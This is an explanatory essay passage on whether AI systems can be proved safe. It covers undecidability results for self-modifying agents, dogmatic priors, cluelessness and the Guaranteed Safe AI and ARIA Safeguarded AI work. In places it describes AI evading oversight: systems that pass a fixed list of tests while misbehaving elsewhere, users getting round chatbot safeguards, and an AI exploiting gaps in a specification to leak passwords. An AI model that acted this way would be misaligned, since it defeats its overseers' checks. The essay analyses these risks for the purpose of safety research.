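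Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disputes the use of Rice's theorem. Fox develops a formal theory of machines' traits, such as being moral or contained, and finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an algorithm could detect a given trait. Detecting these traits in an arbitrary machine is therefore not necessarily impossible, but this result does not provide a method for doing so. Fox calls certainty "a tremendously high bar", but thinks it may be possible for particular designs and wishes, such as being able to switch off a robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning.

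If a question is undecidable, a more intelligent checker would not help. Fox argues that machines must obey the laws of physics and that, as far as physicists know, no physical process can compute anything an ordinary computer couldn't, given enough time and memory.

### Proofs about agents that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument from Rice's theorem to self-modification. The paper, from June 2026, treats safety as a property of a program's behaviour and represents self-modification by a rule, Φ, that turns any program into its next version. It makes these assumptions:

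- Φ is an algorithm that always produces a new version.
- If two programs behave identically, so do their next versions.
- Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe.
- A program that never gives any output counts as unsafe, and Φ leaves it unsafe.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ will leave its safety status unchanged, that is, whether a safe program will stay safe or an unsafe one will stay unsafe. The proof can apply Rice's theorem "one level up" because keeping the same safety status under Φ is a property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

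Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know that a system is safe now, no algorithm can tell us whether it will be safe after its next change. This doesn't follow from the theorem. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ deletes all the program's answers except the one for the input 0. So if we know that the current program is safe, we also know that the next version won't be. The question is undecidable only because we may not know whether the current program is safe.

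The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose the next version answers an input only if the current version answers it with 0, and otherwise runs forever. A safe program then stays safe only if it answers 0 to everything, and no algorithm can check this for every safe program. Self-modification can therefore make a system's future safety undecidable even when its present safety is known.

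But a designer would have no reason to choose that rule. An agent could instead adopt a change only after proving that the new version would be safe, and otherwise stay as it was. If its proofs were sound, this rule would never make a safe program unsafe, so the theorem would not apply. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting self-modification like this avoids the result, but gives up some capacity for self-improvement. Part of that loss might come from the Löbian obstacle, since the agent may have to turn down an excellent successor whose reasoning it can't prove trustworthy.

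The paper says that only narrow AI can have a permanent certificate of safety, because the system has to stop changing what it computes. But by the paper's definition, an AI that rewrites itself to give the same outputs a million times faster has not changed what it computes. Neither has a program that receives its entire history as input and learns from it, since a single unchanging function describes everything it will ever do. Neither system has to be narrow in the usual sense.

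Real computers are finite, so undecidability may not be the main obstacle to proving that an agent is safe. Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that the problem disappears if designers use only programs that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that an exhaustive search could settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. Engineers usually need to certify only the machine they are building, so the length of the search is the more serious difficulty. Chess has about 10<sup>44</sup> positions, and a computer that examined a billion billion of them every second would need about three billion billion years to check them all. Exhaustive search is therefore hopeless for a complicated AI, and a useful proof would have to rely on some regularity in the program that makes the search unnecessary.

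Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a system can fool any checker that looks only at its behaviour on a finite list of inputs. The system behaves well on the listed inputs and badly on some others, and it can keep doing this even if the list grows after every change. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but the result does not cover a checker that reads the program.

Another suggestion is to have one AI supervise another. According to Gumbau Mezquita, a supervisor that could fully understand a general AI would have to be just as general, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be much simpler than the AI that finds them. Finding the factors of 13,717,421 by hand could take hundreds of divisions, while checking that they are 3,607 and 3,803 takes one multiplication. Before changing itself, an AI could supply a proof that the change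 was safe, and a small, fixed program that people had verified could check the proof. The AI would have to wait for the checker and would lose any safe improvement whose proof was too long, so it might fall behind rivals whose makers did not insist on proof.

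## Can it be guaranteed that a well-meaning agent will succeed?

A proof about an agent's own program can at best establish what the agent will try to do. Whether it succeeds also depends on what it knows, and sometimes even a perfect reasoner can't know enough to make the best choice. *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) describes a doctor, Jill, whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve it but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill John, but Jill has no way to tell which.

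To keep the sums simple, suppose A is certain to bring relief worth 80, a complete cure is worth 100, and John's death is worth −1,000. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, then

$$EU(A)=80\qquad\text{and}\qquad EU(B)=EU(C)=\tfrac12\times 100-\tfrac12\times 1{,}000=-450$$

Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows it isn't the best of the three. John will keep some of his rash, but not because of any fault in Jill's values or reasoning. B would be the better choice only if she were more than 98 per cent sure that it was the cure.

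Nobody can guarantee that Jill will give John the best drug, however kind and clever she is. But if she is right about A, she can guarantee that the treatment won't kill him.

### Objective and subjective "ought"

Philosophers describe Jill's position by distinguishing several senses of "ought". In the *objective* sense, what she ought to do depends on the facts, so she ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure. In the *subjective* sense it depends on what she believes, and in the *prospective* sense it depends on her evidence.

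What an agent objectively, subjectively and prospectively ought to do can all differ. Suppose C is the cure and the medical literature favours neither B nor C, but Jill has misread a table and is 99 per cent sure that the cure is B. Given her belief, the expected value of B is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, which is more than A's 80. She objectively ought to prescribe C, subjectively ought to prescribe B and prospectively ought to prescribe A. If she prescribes B and John dies, she has still kept any promise to try to help him.

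According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, some philosophers think "ought" has only one of these senses and disagree about which, while others accept more than one. The objective sense can't be the only one that matters, because in Jackson's case we would blame Jill for prescribing B even if it turned out to be the cure, and she can't follow the advice "prescribe the cure".

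We cannot connect the senses by saying that people ought to do whatever is most likely to be objectively right, because it also matters how bad an act would be if it were not the best. B has an even chance of being objectively right and A has none, so Jill would gamble with John's life by following this rule.

### Predicting the outcome but not the actions

We can sometimes be confident about an outcome without knowing how an agent will bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player can't predict either man's next move, and would make the same guess for both, but can still predict that Kasparov will win. A visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict that they will get there without being able to predict any of the turns.

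The visitor has to believe that the friend wants them to catch their flight, and also that the friend can plan a route and knows the city. Suppose the visitor is 99 per cent sure of the friend's aim, 95 per cent sure that the friend can find the way, and 90 per cent sure that the traffic will let them arrive in time. If these are independent and all necessary, the chance of catching the flight is

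$$0.99\times 0.95\times 0.90\approx 0.846$$

A guarantee about the friend's intention would raise this only to 0.855. The rest of the doubt concerns competence and the roads.

We usually judge an agent competent at a task because it has succeeded at similar ones. Kasparov's record is good evidence that he will win at chess, but not that he could land an aeroplane. A superintelligent agent might be competent at almost everything, in which case its values would matter most. Bostrom once suggested that such agents could make the world conform to their values, so we might predict what the world will look like by working out what they will value. Guaranteeing that such an agent means well would then come close to guaranteeing that it succeeds.

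*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes Bostrom's suggestion but is much less optimistic. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligent system will do to reach its goals, even if they know those goals. A person who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the system. But a superintelligent system is by definition more intelligent than any person. He concludes that completely safe AI will always be impossible, though people can still make AI safer.

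The argument shows at most that nobody can predict *every* decision. People can still predict some facts about a decision without predicting the decision itself. For example, they can predict that the chess program whose final step rejects illegal moves will make a legal move. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random predictions are possible, and notes that the developers of Deep Blue, a chess computer, could predict that it would try to win but not which moves it would make.

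His other, stronger reason for concern is that he thinks most of the many ways to reach any goal have harmful side effects. In chess, only the result counts, so Kasparov's supporters needn't care how he wins. The visitor, however, wants to reach the airport without the friend running over a cyclist. To be confident of that, the visitor has to trust that the friend can find the airport, cares about cyclists and is good at avoiding them.

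### Beliefs that defeat a good aim

Bostrom's suggestion also assumes that an extremely intelligent agent will have accurate beliefs about what its actions would do. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this assumption can fail even for AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-maximising agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI gives some prior probability to every environment that a computer program could describe, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Suppose that its reward perfectly measures how well people are doing, so there is nothing wrong with its aim.

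Suppose AIXI is treating a long series of patients, and its reward is the share of them it cures. The old medicine cures 10 per cent and a new one would cure 90 per cent. But AIXI starts out about 95 per cent sure that if it ever uses the new medicine, nobody will be cured again. Even if the new medicine would otherwise cure everyone, AIXI expects to cure at most about 5 per cent of patients by using it, so it sticks to the old one.

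AIXI's experience never corrects this belief. The old medicine cures 10 per cent of patients whether or not the new one would bring disaster, so its results aren't evidence for either possibility. AIXI can even predict the results of its own treatments perfectly.

Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*, and prove that one exists for any policy a computer could follow. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and choose any small positive number ε. The prior makes AIXI believe, with probability 1/(1 + ε), that departing from the policy leads to a reward of 0 forever. The value of departing is then at most

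$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon$$

so AIXI follows the policy for as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. In a task of predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s, for instance, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI get only one in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

The robot that couldn't believe its owner wanted water had given that a probability of zero. AIXI's prior gives the truth some probability, but AIXI never does the experiment that would support it. Giving every possibility some probability is therefore not enough to ensure that an agent will learn.

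Other priors cause different failures. One makes AIXI indifferent between all its actions for as long as it cares about the future. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another prior that stops a computationally limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

Leike and Hutter designed their priors to make an agent fail, and say they should be considered unnatural. No sensible designer would choose one. But Leike and Hutter also report that nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify a natural prior. People have a milder version of the problem when they never try anything new because they are sure they would regret it. An agent with good aims and perfect reasoning isn't guaranteed to succeed unless it also starts with suitable beliefs.

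### Exploration and irreversible mistakes

An obvious remedy is to make the agent try new things from time to time, which works well if it can recover from its mistakes. Leike and Hutter mention an exception to their results for *ergodic* environments, where, roughly, an agent can always return to any situation it has left. In these environments, an agent that looks far enough ahead eventually does as well as possible.

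Many real mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent faces two unmarked doors, one leading to a garden and the other to a pit with no way out. It can reach the garden only by opening a door, and whichever door it opens may lead to the pit, so it cannot guarantee that it will reach the garden, however long it thinks about the doors.

Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that explores enough to overcome a bad prior. On average over time, its results approach the best it could achieve from its current situation. But an agent at the bottom of a pit it can't escape also meets this standard, because none of its available actions would do better. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to explore even when it knows that an action is very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

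Jill could face the same problem. Suppose she expects many more patients with John's complaint, and whichever drug cures John would cure all of them. Trying B on John would show her which drug that is. Compared with giving him A, this lowers his expected utility by 530, but it raises each later patient's by 20, because she could give them a cure instead of partial relief. If utilities add up across patients, the experiment is worthwhile once she expects at least 27 later patients.

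Most people would be appalled by a doctor who gave one patient an even chance of dying so that 27 other people could have clearer skin. One response is to forbid any act whose chance of killing an innocent person is above some limit, such as 0.1 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two difficulties with this: any particular limit is hard to justify, and several acts that are each below the limit can exceed it together. For example, two independent acts that each carry a 0.08 per cent risk carry a combined risk of about 0.16 per cent. An agent that explores often would eventually have to stop or let the total risk keep growing.

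### Effects nobody can foresee

Jill knows which drug to prescribe even though she doesn't know what the drugs will do. James Lenman argued in 2000 that people who care about *all* the consequences of their actions usually don't even know which action to choose. Picking up a pen with the left hand instead of the right could, through a long chain of small effects, lead to more typhoons over the next thousand years. Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*.

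Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that choosing which hand to use for the pen is an easy case. Nothing suggests that either hand is more likely to cause typhoons, so we can treat the two chances as equal and ignore them. Lenman doubts that any available principle is strong enough to justify this. Greaves thinks the harder cases are those in which the evidence points both ways and it is unclear how to weigh it.

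Suppose a health programme is certain to do 10 units of good this decade. It might also change the course of later centuries, for better or worse, by a million units. If the chance of the bad change exceeds the chance of the good one by 1 in 100,000, the expected loss cancels out the immediate benefit. Nobody can estimate such chances that precisely.

Lenman thinks the long-run effects often don't fade, because small events affect which people are later born. The evidence may also support only a range of probabilities, so the programme's expected value would be a range too. Greaves tentatively concludes that what we ought to do may then be indeterminate. Some other theories would permit almost anything, while others still yield a definite answer by assuming a particular attitude to imprecise risks.

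People may also be unable to think of the consequences that will matter most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares us to Neolithic people trying to anticipate their effects on the twenty-first century. An agent far more intelligent than us would foresee more, but it too would face possibilities it had never considered.

No one can honestly guarantee that an agent's actions will turn out well in every respect and for all time. Anyone who guarantees an outcome has to specify which effects the guarantee covers and for how long.

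### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to make such limited guarantees about AI systems. It compares this to progress in bridge engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. The paper argues that tests alone can't provide this level of assurance for AI, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, for example, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

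The approach has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The table applies these components to a delivery robot in a hospital.

| Component | Example | What could still go wrong |
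|---|---|---|
| World model | Nobody moves faster than 3 metres per second. The robot detects everyone before they come within 5 metres, and can stop in one second from its top speed of 1 metre per second | Someone runs, or steps out from behind a door |
| Safety specification | The robot never touches anyone while it is moving | The robot parks across a fire exit |
| Verifier | A program that checks a proof that the robot meets the specification | The program has a bug |

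Suppose the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 5 metres. While it is stopping, the person can cover at most 3 metres and the robot at most 1, so it stops before they meet. This proof doesn't require predicting where people will go. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach to human behaviour, which allows for a range of possible actions and checks that the system is safe for all of them.

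A robot this cautious will hardly move in a busy corridor. It would still satisfy the specification, since a robot that never moves can't bump into anyone. Like drug A, the guarantee prevents the worst result but doesn't ensure the best one.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, a sound upper limit on the probability of failure is at level 9, and they think strong guarantees require at least level 8. They also rank specifications, and the highest-ranked one captures everything people might want in every situation. A guarantee of complete success would need a specification like that.

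Even a much more modest specification, such as that a chatbot never give harmful advice, is difficult because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. We could instead require the chatbot never to give advice that it *believes* to be harmful, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that we would then need a reliable way to extract its beliefs. This requirement would also be closer to a guarantee about intention, because a chatbot with false beliefs about medicine could satisfy it and still poison someone.

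### The chance that the model is wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that a system is at least 99.9 per cent likely to be safe according to a world model, and we are 95 per cent sure that the model is adequate. If it isn't, the proof gives no assurance at all. The probability of safety that we can rely on is therefore only

$$0.95\times 0.999=0.94905$$

or about 94.9 per cent. The true probability may be higher, because a system can behave safely even if the model is wrong. A perfect proof would raise the figure only to 95 per cent, while becoming 99 per cent sure of the model would raise it to 98.9.

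Errors in the model also matter more over time. If a system is proved safe in a model that has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that it will really be safe for *n* steps with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an ε of 1 in 10,000 per hour, the probability of staying safe is 99.8 per cent for a day but only 42 per cent for a year. Proving the system safe for one day at a time wouldn't by itself improve the figure for the year. It would help if people used each day's observations to correct the model before approving the system for another day.

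Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a backup if the world stops matching the model. The backup has to suit the task. For example, a self-driving car can't just switch off on a motorway, so it needs a simpler controller that can bring it to a safe stop.

### Objections to guaranteed safe AI

A co-author of the paper answered its critics in a blog post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One commenter called it "risible" to claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. The commenter liked the idea of monitoring, but thought it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That seems too harsh, since a guarantee that depends on a model gives people good reason to check whether the model still holds, though the word "guaranteed" does suggest something stronger.

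A more basic objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which would weaken the guarantee accordingly. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to use one, but it doesn't show that anyone can make the assumptions accurate enough.

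Another reply is that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require an accurate model of the world. On this view, if AI can be that dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. However, an attacker may need less knowledge than a defender. A burglar has to know only one way into a building, while a guard who promises that nobody will get in has to know them all.

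Human psychology may be the hardest thing to model. A critic responding to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could describe a range of human reactions that was certain to include the real ones. A modeler can easily set a limit on how fast people walk, but not on what they might do after reading a message. If the model allows every reaction, the verifier can't prove that any message is safe, but if it excludes some, a sufficiently persuasive AI might produce one of them. Such a guarantee would therefore give little protection against the well-meaning but persuasive AI that worried Dai.

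### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work, such as managing energy grids or supply chains, under mathematical safety guarantees. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) announced that nine teams across the UK would develop methods for providing such guarantees.

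The programme then changed course because AI had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, as he explains in ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. He had planned to fund a team to train specialised AI for the programme, but now thought that general-purpose models would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs.

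In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, the programme's new director, set out a revised plan in May 2026. The original plan aimed to build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks what the AI proposes before it is carried out. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

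According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the programme is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the existing ones can finish. It says rapid progress has disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

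Software is a promising place to start because people design the rules it follows, so a model of it can be very accurate. In an earlier American programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

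Researchers now want AI agents to write software along with proofs that it is correct, rather than trying to prove that an AI will act safely in the world. If a reliable checker accepts the proof, the software is guaranteed to meet its specification, whatever the AI's intentions.

But an AI with bad aims could exploit whatever the specification leaves out. It might write a firewall that blocks every forbidden connection, as the specification requires, but leaks passwords through a permitted one. Ammann writes that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, has not yet settled how much people can gain from AI agents without trusting them.
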